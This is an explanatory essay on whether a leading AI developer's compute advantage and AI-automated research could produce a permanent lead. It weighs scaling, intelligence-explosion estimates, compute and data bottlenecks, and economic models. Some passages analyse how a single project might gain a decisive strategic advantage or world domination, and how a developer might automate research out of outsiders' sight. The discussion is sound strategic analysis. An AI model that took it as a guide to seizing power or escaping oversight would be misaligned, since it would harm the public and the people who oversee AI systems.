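# Would a leap by the best-equipped AI developer leave rivals permanently behind, and does believing so make developers race?

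## What the claim says and the terms it uses

A handful of companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and they compete largely by buying computing power. Some people who work at these companies, or study them, argue that whoever first turns a dominant stock of computing power into a large enough jump in capability will stay ahead permanently. If so, a lead of a few months could decide who controls a very powerful technology. A company that believes this claim has a motive to hurry, and perhaps to skimp on safety, even if the claim is false.

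An often-quoted version of the claim comes from the pitch deck that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, used to raise money from investors in early 2023. The news site TechCrunch obtained the deck. According to AIwire's *AI Startup Anthropic Pursues $5B Investment for OpenAI Showdown* (2023), which relayed TechCrunch's findings, Anthropic wanted $5 billion over two years to compete with OpenAI and enter a dozen industries. It planned to spend $1 billion over 18 months on "Claude-Next", a model ten times more powerful than those of the day. Anthropic wrote that such models "could begin to automate large portions of the economy", and that the companies that trained the best models of 2025/26 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

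The sentence comes from a pitch deck, and a company asking for billions has every reason to make early investment look decisive. It is good evidence that Anthropic thought the claim fit to put before investors, weaker evidence of what the company's leaders believed, and no evidence that the claim is true.

Readers have also disagreed about the word "anyone". Literally, it covers every rival, including OpenAI and Google. This reading suits the setting, since few investors would put up such sums for a plan to stay level with the main competitor. A narrower reading is that it means only newcomers. Two or three established developers might keep pace with each other while nobody else can afford to join them. A newcomer would have to spend billions on a model, and the incumbents could respond by cutting prices or releasing an improvement they had been holding back, leaving the newcomer with the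 third-best product and few customers. Intel and AMD shared the market for PC processors in roughly this way. The plural "companies" in Anthropic's sentence is weak evidence for the narrower reading.

The choice of reading affects what would refute the claim. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google stay close together, the literal reading is wrong but the narrow one could still be right. If a newcomer reaches the front, both are wrong. The models of 2025/26 have since come out, so we can test the forecast against how long leads have lasted.

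### How developers make a model, and the basic terms

A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. In training, an algorithm runs the model on examples and adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two main stages. Pre-training gives the model broad knowledge from huge datasets and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training refines the model for particular uses, for example by rewarding correct answers in mathematics. Researchers call running the finished model inference. Inference also takes computing power, and newer models use more of it because they work through intermediate steps before they answer. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

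People in the field call this computing power *compute*. Developers need it to train models, run them and do the experiments that lead to the next one, and these uses compete for the same chips. Analysts often measure a company's stock in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. They measure a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Anthropic estimated that training Claude-Next would take 10^25 operations, on "tens of thousands" of chips. The Frontier supercomputer, the fastest in the world at the time according to AIwire, could do at most 1.1 × 10^18 operations a second, so it would have needed about 105 days at peak speed.

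A *cluster* is a large group of AI chips linked so that they can work on one training run. A company can own many chips and still lack a large cluster if the chips are scattered across data centres or are being used to serve customers. A company can therefore lead its rivals in total compute but trail them in the size of the largest training run it can do, or the reverse.

A *frontier developer* is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability of the day. The act reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines the term more precisely, as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. A "large" frontier developer also had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Claude-Next, the model that was supposed to help put its maker permanently ahead of rivals, would fall short of the compute threshold by a factor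 of ten. California's legislature apparently expected the threshold to become outdated, since it told the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year from 2027.

Two measures of being ahead are easy to confuse. A *time lead* is how many months the follower will take to reach the leader's current capability. A *capability gap* is how much more capable the leader is than the follower at the same moment. Suppose capability doubles every *d* months, on some scale where doubling makes sense, and the time lead is *L* months. The leader is then 2^(*L*/*d*) times as capable as the follower. With a time lead of six months, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable if capability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month.

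Much of the older argument about lasting leads depends on this arithmetic. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made that argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to the summary of his fifth chapter in *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), leading projects in past technologies were typically a few months to a few years ahead of their nearest rivals. Such a lead is modest in ordinary times, but if progress accelerates steeply, a project that starts just behind may still be far inferior when the leader's system surpasses human abilities.

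*Diffusion* is the spread of ideas, staff, models and methods from the leader to followers. Engineers change employers, researchers publish, and some companies release their models for anyone to download. Diffusion can also happen through *distillation*, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Bengio and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that used the outputs of its reasoning model R1 to refine another of its models, V3, reportedly for about $10,000 on top of the cost of pre-training. DeepSeek owned both models, but a follower that does this with a leader's model gets some of what the leader paid for at low cost.

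### Five links in the argument

The reasoning behind the pitch deck is roughly as follows. More compute gives a developer a jump in capability, which speeds up its further progress or increases its income. The gain does not spread to rivals, so they cannot catch up. Developers who believe all of this hurry. Different kinds of evidence bear on each step, and a finding about one step is little evidence about the next.

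The best-supported part of the claim is that more compute makes models more capable. Researchers have observed regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the resources that go into a model and how well it performs. These relationships describe smooth improvement, so they don't by themselves show that a dominant cluster would produce a leap. That depends on how much bigger the cluster is than the runner-up's and how steeply capability rises with compute. Both can be estimated from data on who owns chips and on how scores change with the size of training runs. Methods matter as well. Bengio and colleagues note that earlier gains came largely from making models bigger, while recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use. In an essay on how the United States and China might stand in 2028, Anthropic calls compute the most important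 ingredient for frontier models, yet assesses the lead in compute separately from the lead in model intelligence.

A jump could lead to further gains in two ways. The first is research feedback, in which better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. If this feedback is strong enough for progress to keep accelerating, the result is an intelligence explosion. The second is revenue, because a developer with a better model earns more and can buy more chips. Measurements of how much faster researchers work with AI provide evidence about research feedback, and company accounts provide evidence about revenue. Both also require growth models to estimate whether the effect is strong enough to widen a lead.

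The history of how technologies spread is a reason to doubt the claim. In a reply to Bostrom that KatjaGrace published alongside the summary, AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that new technologies usually spread through the whole world, or at most stay within one country or a wartime coalition. A small group with a technical advantage will do further research more slowly than everyone else combined, unless the advantage is large enough to outweigh the difference in size. Anyone who expects AI to be an exception has to explain what makes it unusual. The direct evidence is the record of how many months followers have taken to match each new model, and what is known about how they did it.

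Shutting rivals out takes more than staying ahead of them, since a company can be second for twenty years and make good money. Rivals are shut out only if they run out of funds or chips, give up because they expect to lose, or meet obstacles that the leader puts in their way. The natural evidence is market entries and exits, along with economic models of when a gap closes or widens.

These four links are about the world, and the argument for the claim needs all of them to hold. Someone who gave each a 70 per cent chance, assuming the ones before it held, should give the whole chain about 24 per cent. That may be a little low for the claim itself, since a lead could also last for reasons outside the chain, such as a government's backing.

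The remaining link is about what people do. A belief can make developers hurry whether or not it is true, and a lead could turn out to be permanent without anybody having raced for it. Theoretical models of races, experiments in which people play for money, and the documents and conduct of the companies are the places to look. Nor does hurrying follow automatically from the belief. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis about the United States and China, separates four propositions that advocates of racing tend to run together:

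- AI that would give a superpower complete dominance is possible.
- It would be good for the United States to have it first.
- The United States can get it soon enough to justify the investment.
- Trying is still the best course once rivals have reacted.

The last of these does not follow from the others, because a rival that sees the effort may start one of its own. Likewise, a developer that is sure the first to arrive wins everything will not necessarily choose to race. It might prefer a speed limit that binds every developer to a race it could lose.

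### Ahead in the market, and ahead of everyone

Bostrom calls the most extreme form of being ahead a *decisive strategic advantage*, which he defines as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient" for its holder "to achieve complete world domination". A commercial lead falls far short of this, because a company with the best model and most of the revenue still pays taxes, obeys courts and depends on suppliers, and a government can take it over.

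Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. If productivity stands in for capability, a six-month lead produces a ratio that large only when capability doubles about every two weeks. One of KatjaGrace's readers, diegocaleiro, objected that Christiano's threshold was too high, because controlling a well-chosen part of the world, such as its armies, might be enough.

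Mateusz argues that being much more powerful than an opponent often fails to deliver control. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, but did not get the political outcomes it wanted. The comparison is imperfect because those wars were limited by what American voters would accept, and the kind of advantage Bostrom had in mind might remove such limits. But it does show that even a very large capability gap has to be converted into power by some further step. KatjaGrace describes how that step could fail even when the AI is overwhelmingly capable. If its maker sells copies to many buyers, each copy serves its buyer's ends, and no single actor holds the advantage.

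EA Forum's encyclopaedia entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds two qualifications. The advantage is relative to the holder's surroundings, so a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination can also require much more than the power to destroy, because the dominant party may have to be safe from every existing and future attack.

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, uses the term *decisive economic advantage* for a lead that economic feedback widens until the follower can no longer contest it. Such an advantage falls between the commercial lead and world domination. It concerns income gaps between economies and excludes military power.

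### Behind for years, or behind for good

"Too far ahead to catch up" can mean that rivals will need years to catch up or that they never will. Sytsma distinguishes a temporary first-mover advantage from a lead that reinforces itself. The difference is whether the gap is shrinking or growing, and its current size can be misleading. A follower who is three years behind but gains four months every year draws level after nine years, while one who is three months behind and loses another month every year never does.

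Few people who make the claim say that rivals would never catch up. Anthropic wrote of "subsequent cycles", presumably the next few generations of models. Sytsma's definition covers "relevant strategic timescales" and allows for large outside shocks that could restore the balance. Probably no one could prove the strict version, in which no follower ever catches up whatever happens.

A lead of a few years could still have permanent effects if the leader used it before rivals caught up. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but it did not turn that monopoly into lasting domination. KatjaGrace's readers disagreed about whether it could have. One thought that a quick attack on Soviet cities, followed by more bombs as they were built, might have been enough if the country had no time to recover. Another answered that the Soviet Union had already survived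 losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and would more likely have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe.

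## Arguments that a head start in AI would grow

Most arguments that a head start in AI would grow begin with the idea that an AI model, unlike an atomic bomb, may be able to design a better successor. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that because AI systems can eventually help to make smarter ones, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" (quoted in Whitfill and Wu, 2025, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*). Amodei was writing about the United States and China, but the reasoning applies to companies too.

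### How AI could speed up its own improvement

A developer whose model can do everything its research staff do could run as many copies as its chips allow and set them to improving software. In this debate, software means everything except the chips: algorithms, training methods, data, and the programs that let a model use tools. Better software makes each copy need less computing power or do better research. The developer then gets more research from the same chips, which improves the software again. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) uses the term "software intelligence explosion" for progress that keeps accelerating in this way without new hardware. AI could also help design better chips, but that loop is slower because chip factories take years to build, while a developer can use a better model almost as soon as it finishes training.

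The automated workforce could be very large. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's chips could do the work of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that a frontier developer employs now. The true figure could be ten times higher or lower. The estimate divides the chips' daily output of roughly 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) by the about 500,000 tokens a model uses on a research task that would take a person eight hours. It assumes that an expert-level model would cost no more to run than today's models and that no chips are used to serve customers.

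Researchers find the easy improvements first, which works against the loop. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the efficiency of the software, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, the doublings take two months, then three, then four and a half, and progress slows. If they take three papers and then four and a half, the doublings take two months, then one and a half, then a little over one, and progress accelerates. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates only if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last, because the number of researchers doubles each time.

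The *returns parameter*, r, is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research input, meaning all the research ever done in the field, doubles once. At r = 1, software improves at a steady exponential rate. By Eth and Davidson's arithmetic, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes a month. If r is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software still improves about thirtyfold in the first year, so progress could be dramatic for a while even if the feedback loop fades. If r is 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

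Chan and colleagues derive the same threshold from an equation that economists use for innovation. If A is the quality of software and E is the amount of research labour, then

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ.

Here β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much adding researchers increases progress. Once AI does all the research, E is proportional to A, and the percentage growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). That rate rises over time if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is larger than 1.

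### How large r might be

Nobody can yet observe r under full automation, so researchers estimate it by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the human effort behind it has grown. Eth and Davidson collected estimates by the research group Epoch AI, whose central values were 1.4 for computer vision, 0.8 for computer chess and 3.5 for programs that solve a type of logic puzzle. They also made a rough estimate of 4 for algorithms in general, because efficiency had improved by about 28 per cent a year while the number of programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 per cent. After raising the figures to account for kinds of progress that the data miss, they settled on a best guess of 1 to 4.

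Later estimates lie towards the bottom of that range. Most of them come from *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (Davidson and Houlden), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026).

| Source | Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
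| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Cost of running models (mainly) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

All four central estimates are above 1, but three of the ranges extend well below it. The estimates are also less independent than the number of papers suggests, because a handful of people who share data wrote most of this literature.

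The data have known faults. Ho and Whitfill counted published papers to measure research on language models, which misses ideas from other fields, such as a widely used design feature that came largely from computer vision. Chan and colleagues point out that compute was growing quickly throughout the period, so some of the progress that the estimates credit to researchers may have come from more chips. If so, r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips. On the other hand, most estimates leave out post-training, where much recent progress has happened.

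Tadepalli also objects that the standard model treats research labour as a single quantity, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could always outdo a star researcher. In his version, AI has to become both more efficient, so that the same chips do more research, and more capable, so that it can do a larger share of research tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to humans limit the pace of research, and if only capability improves, a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more tasks. An explosion therefore needs returns above 1 for both efficiency and capability.

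Tadepalli puts the returns on efficiency at 1.07, as in the table, because efficiency has grown only slightly faster than research staff. For capability, he uses measurements of the longest tasks that models can complete. He calculates that each doubling in length automates about 60 per cent of the work that still needs humans, which gives returns of 3.45. When he varied the inputs across their plausible ranges, an explosion occurred in 49 per cent of the simulations. He warns against reading this as a probability, since it depends on the ranges he chose. A firmer result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of runs. Better data on efficiency would remove more uncertainty than better data on everything else combined.

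The explosion would also be slow if r were just above 1. Eth and Davidson's rule implies that at r = 1.07, each doubling of software takes about 4 per cent less time than the last. Software would have to double about fifty times before progress was ten times as fast, and it might reach physical limits first. The higher estimates of r imply a much faster explosion. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's results and calculate that the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about 17 months if nothing else limited it.

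That calculation sets λ at 1.40, so doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace. Tadepalli does not let λ exceed 1, on the grounds that researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. With λ at 1 and the same r, the tenfold rise would take about 23 months, which is still fast but would give a follower half a year longer to respond.

### A short lead and a large gap

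If AI speeds up AI research, the capability gap between two developers can widen even when the leader's head start in time stays the same, because the gap depends on how fast capability doubles. For two developers on the same path three months apart, cutting the doubling time from six months to one widens the gap from about 1.4-fold to eightfold, though the follower still reaches each level three months after the leader.

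The table below shows the two developers from the month the leader's progress speeds up, assuming the leader hits a ceiling after ten monthly doublings.

| Month | Leader's capability | Follower's capability | Leader's multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 128 | 8 |
| 12 | 1,024 | 512 | 2 |
| 13 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1 |

With steady monthly doublings, a three-month lead stays an eightfold gap. The gap keeps widening only if r is above 1, meaning that each doubling takes less time than the last. In Eth and Davidson's example with r = 3, the doubling times add up to only 81 days, at which point the formula gives infinite progress. A follower three months behind would not have started its first monthly doubling when the leader reached whatever limit exists. With r = 0.7, the gap shrinks even if progress has no limit, from about fivefold on day 90 to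 less than twofold on day 300.

Software improvement must have a ceiling, because a given set of chips can only run so many different programs. Eth and Davidson expect r to fall as software approaches that ceiling, but nobody knows how far away it is. The largest training runs in 2025 used perhaps a hundred times as much computation as a human brain performs in its first thirty years, which suggests that learning methods could still improve a lot. Davidson and Houlden's model takes both r and the distance to the ceiling as inputs.

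The follower would fully catch up at the ceiling only if it had as much hardware as the leader. A leader with twice the chips could still run twice as many copies of an equally good model. It would probably also have progressed faster, which would have lengthened its time lead. The leader might also use its eightfold advantage to do something irreversible in the months before the follower caught up. Without extra hardware or an irreversible action, research feedback gives the leader a large but temporary advantage.

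### Whether extra researchers would wait for chips

AI researchers find out what works by running experiments, and experiments need compute. If a developer had a million automated researchers but the same chips as before, most of the researchers might have to wait to run their experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out a more exact form of this objection before arguing against it. Economists use the *elasticity of substitution* to measure how easily one input can replace another. If it is below 1, adding labour without adding equipment eventually stops helping. One estimate for American manufacturing is 0.7. If AI research were like manufacturing, and labour and compute mattered equally, progress could never go faster than about six times today's speed, however many AI researchers were added.

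Whitfill and Wu tried to directly measure the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour in AI research. They looked at how the ratio of compute to staff changed at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, as compute got cheaper relative to wages. The companies shifted heavily towards compute, which gives an elasticity of 2.58. This means labour and compute replace each other easily, and an intelligence explosion is possible.

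They then repeated the analysis, assuming that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models. Those models have grown so much that each such experiment has become more expensive, even though compute has become cheaper. This gave an elasticity of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

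The evidence for either number is thin. There are only 27 observations, and the authors had to assume that every company in every year spent a third as much on research compute as on training. In the second analysis, this comes close to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. But the two results do show that the disagreement is about how large experiments need to be. If small experiments are informative, better software reduces the compute each one needs, so the developer can run more of them on the same chips. That gain disappears if experiments have to grow with the largest models.

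Forethought gives a good reason to doubt that algorithmic progress depends on near-frontier experiments. Over the previous ten years, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of compute, so the number of such experiments possible fell sharply. If they were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and Forethought thinks it did not. OpenAI also predicted some properties of GPT-4 from runs with less than a thousandth of the compute. Chan and colleagues note, however, that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains in big training runs but relatively small gains in small ones. A developer that ran only small experiments might have underrated it.

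Forethought adds that factory data describe what happens when a company hires more workers, while AI researchers would also get smarter and think faster. It concludes that the speed limit is probably above thirty times today's pace and would matter only late in an explosion. Even so, Forethought, one of the main advocates of taking this scenario seriously, gives only a 10 to 40 per cent chance that better software could raise effective training compute (chips multiplied by software efficiency) 100,000-fold within a year on fixed hardware.

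Ho and Whitfill are more pessimistic about progress on fixed hardware. They estimate that compute accounts for about two thirds of the research effort at a company like OpenAI. If labour grows and compute does not, only the remaining third of the effort grows, so they divide every estimate of r by three, which puts all of their central estimates below 1. This correction assumes that labour can moderately substitute for compute, to a degree somewhere between Whitfill and Wu's results.

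Some steps also take time no matter how many researchers work on them. Ho and Whitfill remark that some discoveries depend on earlier ones, so adding brilliant researchers cannot speed up progress without limit. Frontier training runs can take three months or more. Developers can repeatedly improve a model after pre-training instead of starting again, but nobody knows how much they can improve it this way.

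A shortage of compute is a better argument against an intelligence explosion than against a lasting lead. It would weaken the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, but it would not necessarily help the follower. If experiments limit progress, the developer with the most chips can run the most experiments, and it keeps this advantage for as long as it has more chips.

### Whether data would run short

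Models also need training data, and Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028 the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Developers increasingly have models generate their own training material, which works well in mathematics and programming because a computer can check the answers. It is unclear how well this will work in fields where nobody can check an answer quickly.

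Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports arguments for and against such a bottleneck. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote several of the works on r, expects automated researchers to find methods that learn from far less data. He says humans prove this is possible, since a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, many orders of magnitude less practice than self-driving cars have needed. He argues that a system that had learned law and drug discovery quickly from digital practice would probably have learned how to learn, and might need only a few real examples to learn a new field.

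Tom Reed, a former researcher at the think tank GovAI, replies that much of the necessary data does not exist, because running a huge cluster or making chips depends on knowledge that people have never written down. Reed thinks that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, collecting enough data would take months and the first attempt would fail. He thinks such delays would add years to the process. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for frontier developers, has a similar problem today because there are few experts in attacking AI systems whom he can hire to design the tasks.

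Reed's objection seems weaker for AI research than for the world at large, because AI research takes place mostly on computers and a developer has records of its own work. A leader might therefore get far ahead in programming and AI research while its models remained mediocre at running a factory. This unevenness would give rivals and governments more time. The leader could also have an advantage in data, since the company with the most customers sees the most real problems.

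In a 2026 note for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, two researchers considered possible obstacles to a long and rapid acceleration, including shortages of data, compute and experiments, and the possibility that AI improves at research without improving much at other work. They did not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming and could not rule out such an acceleration, which is a much weaker claim than expecting one. They describe their numerical estimates as a very loose first draft.

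### A decisive lead without an explosion

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a single developer could get far ahead even if the research-feedback argument is wrong. For the sake of argument, he accepted Christiano's picture of the future, in which many projects share steady progress, as in the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He still gave at least a 30 per cent chance that a single AI project would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

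His argument starts with the claim that, several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have defeated the entire world of thirty years earlier. Germany in 1939 would have overwhelmed the armies of 1910, and iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within a decade. No country ever got thirty years ahead of its contemporaries. But if progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, thirty years' worth would take between about four months and three years, and a company might manage a lead of that length.

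Christiano objects that a leader would have to innovate faster than everyone else combined. Kokotajlo answers with a toy model in which each project either publishes its innovations for everyone to use or hoards them for itself. In this model, the leader only needs to be faster than the next-best hoarder, because it can also use everything the rest of the world publishes.

Hoarding innovations can widen a leader's lead, but the effect can be small. Suppose outsiders publish 80 innovations a year, while the leader makes 12 and the runner-up makes 8, and each keeps its own secret. After three years the leader can use 276 innovations and the runner-up 264. The gap is growing, though the leader made only 12 of every 100 innovations. But the runner-up gains 88 a year, so it is less than two months behind. Hoarding produces a long lead only if the leader does a large share of all research, or if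 its private innovations speed up its own work. Kokotajlo expects the second, which is a milder form of research feedback.

Kokotajlo thinks a single project can keep secrets better than an economy can, and that spying will not speed up as much as research does. Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology at home by law, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled it out. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American atomic bomb project and still took four years longer to build a bomb. In a period of very fast progress, a much shorter delay could be enough for the leader to pull further ahead.

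He then describes a leader whose advantage shrinks from a year to six months because of leaks and sales, and equates those six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. At his original speeds, six months would equal only 5 to 50 years. Most of that range is below the thirty years his military examples rely on, so the scenario requires faster progress or better secrecy than he originally assumed.

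Rivals could form a coalition and share their research. Kokotajlo doubts they would manage it, because he thinks AI progress depends on a few talented people talking face to face, which is harder to pool than trade. But if progress depends mainly on chips, as much of the later evidence suggests, a coalition could simply combine its members' clusters. He also points out that a successful coalition would itself be a project with a decisive advantage, although the company that had hoped to win alone would not have achieved that.

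### Keeping the best model inside the company

Kokotajlo expected leading companies to "go quiet" at some point and keep their innovations to themselves. Research feedback gives them another reason to do so. If a developer's best model is excellent at AI research, selling it to the public would speed up competitors' research too. A follower with enough chips could use the model to build the next one without paying for the generations in between. It could also copy some of the model's abilities through distillation.

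The leader could avoid this by using its best model only for its own research and selling a weaker one. Chan and colleagues note that developers already use new systems internally before releasing them, and that a company could automate much of its research without outsiders noticing. Rivals might not know whether they were behind, or by how much.

It is doubtful that a company could keep its best model to itself for long. Kokotajlo pointed out that DeepMind had gone years without a profit because its parent company paid the bills, and he expected investors to be equally patient with a future leader. But a frontier developer now needs billions of dollars for chips, and a competitor that sells its best model can spend the proceeds on more of them. The faster AI makes the economy grow, the less last year's investment will buy relative to rivals' current earnings. A company that withholds its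 model also can't test it on the messy problems of real customers, which is a serious handicap if Reed is right about data. The company must also protect the model from spies and departing employees, because anyone who steals the weights gets the finished model at once and needs only chips to run it.

A government could solve the money problem by paying for the project out of taxes, though it would then probably want control. A company is more likely to compromise by releasing each model after a delay or limiting how much outsiders can use it. Followers could then work with the leader's last public model, so the delay would set a rough limit on how far behind they fell, provided they had the chips. This limit would help them less if progress were fast. With monthly doubling, a three-month delay would preserve the eightfold gap, and the leader would give up only three months of sales.

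## Could a capability lead become lasting dominance?

A developer that gets far ahead still has to turn its better model into a lasting advantage, such as in income, chips or military power. Sytsma's RAND study of decisive economic advantage models two economies, a leader and a follower, to find when the income gap between them would grow by itself.

### Two economies and four gaps

Each economy makes a single good from capital, human labour and AI. Sytsma assumes that AI can do any job a person can, so a shortage of workers no longer limits output. The technology gap, x, is how much better the leader's AI is. The deployment gap, z, is how much more widely the leader's economy uses it. The hardware gap, h, covers the chips, data centres and electricity needed to run AI, and the capital gap, k, covers other investment, such as factories. Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so 0 means that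 the two sides are level and 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much. The gap in income per person is

y = 0.3k + 0.7(x + z).

The leader starts with an advantage in technology, deployment and hardware, which fades after three months to two years.

| Gap | Change per year | What the second term stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Technology, x | λ₁x + βz | The leader learns from using AI more widely |
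| Deployment, z | λ₂z + ρx | Better AI attracts more use |
| Hardware, h | λ₃h + μy | The leader spends extra income on hardware |

The three λs describe how each gap would change on its own. A negative value means the gap closes, because followers copy the technology, adopt it and build their own data centres. At λ₁ = −0.14, a technology gap halves in about five years. If the leader wants to deploy more AI than its hardware can run, a further term holds deployment back, and what the leader learns then depends on h instead of z. (Sytsma's β is unrelated to the β in Chan and colleagues' equation.)

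### Three routes to a growing gap

An intelligence explosion corresponds to λ₁ > 0, meaning that a technology gap widens on its own. The returns parameter r instead describes how fast the leader progresses, so even with r above 1, the gap could shrink if rivals copied the leader's discoveries quickly enough. Within the ranges Sytsma considers, any positive λ₁ makes the gap grow, whatever the other parameters are.

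The gap can also grow while technology leaks to the follower. In what Sytsma calls the development flywheel, wide use of AI produces data and experience that improve it, and the improvement leads to wider use. The lead grows if the strength of this loop, βρ, exceeds λ₁λ₂, the product of the rates at which the two gaps would otherwise close. If both rates are 20 per cent a year, their product is 0.04, so the lead grows if β and ρ are each slightly above 0.2.

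When hardware limits deployment, whether a lead lasts depends on how the leader spends its money. A richer leader builds more data centres, runs more AI, learns more from it and gets richer still. This loop widens the gap if βμ > λ₁(λ₃ + μ).

A chip shortage can therefore either help the follower catch up or keep it behind. In one of Sytsma's illustrative cases, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and every gap closes at 15 per cent a year. With plenty of hardware, the lead would grow, because βρ (0.08) is greater than λ₁λ₂ (0.0225). But hardware is scarce and μ is 0.05, so the first side of the hardware condition (0.010) is smaller than the second (0.015), and the follower catches up. If the leader doubled μ to 0.1, the first side (0.020) would be larger than the second (0.0075), and the same shortage would lock in the leader's advantage.

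None of the three conditions includes the size of the lead, so a bigger jump can make a lead more likely to last only through its effect on whether hardware runs short. This counts against the claim that a large enough leap puts a developer out of reach, but it is partly a result of using linear equations. In reality, a very large lead might change the parameters, for instance by letting the leader block the follower's access to chips. But Sytsma notes that if followers caught up faster when they were further behind, fewer leads would grow, and those that did would level off at a very large but finite size.

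### What the simulations found

Because the true parameters are unknown, Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. Between 20 and 24 per cent of runs converged, and between 39 and 62 per cent reached a hundredfold income gap by year 20, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responds. A gap that large requires the leader to outgrow the follower by about 26 percentage points a year. The remaining runs diverged more slowly, and after 20 years the leader was on average only 1.3 times as rich as the follower. These runs meet the formal definition of a decisive economic advantage, but few people would call a lead that small dominance.

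These percentages are shares of the parameter combinations tested, not probabilities, and they depend largely on the ranges chosen. Sytsma drew λ₁ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five in eight draws had a positive λ₁, which builds in an intelligence explosion from the start. Of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96 per cent had a positive λ₁. Separating the runs with a positive λ₁ from the rest is more informative, with the size of each group estimated from that range.

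| | λ₁ above zero | λ₁ below zero |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of runs | 2,500 | 1,500 |
| Runs reaching a hundredfold gap | 1,942 (78%) | 82 (5%) |
| Median time to reach it | About 10 years | About 14.5 years |
| Hundredfold gaps averted by strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Average delay where denial failed | 1.3 years | 6.9 years |

Someone who gives a self-widening technology gap a 20 per cent chance, and accepts the rest of the model, should expect a hundredfold gap about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent across all runs. Runs converge only when λ₁ is below zero, and more than half of the runs in that group do.

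The top of the range for λ₁ is also questionable. Sytsma assumed that automated research would make software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress would count towards the technology gap, and that the follower could not obtain a quarter of the gain. This gives roughly 0.5. He offers evidence for the half but none for the quarter. He also seems to confuse a constant yearly gain with a growing one. If a leader's software improves faster by a fixed factor, the leader gains the same amount on a logarithmic scale every year, whereas a positive λ₁ makes the yearly gain itself grow. The highest values may therefore be more extreme than the evidence supports.

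In the 82 other runs, a hundredfold gap opened without an explosion, so this outcome is possible but rare. Reinvestment in hardware produced the gap in 80 of them. The flywheel condition is easy to meet with the values Sytsma sampled, but a leader that deploys AI quickly soon runs short of chips, and the hardware condition then applies instead.

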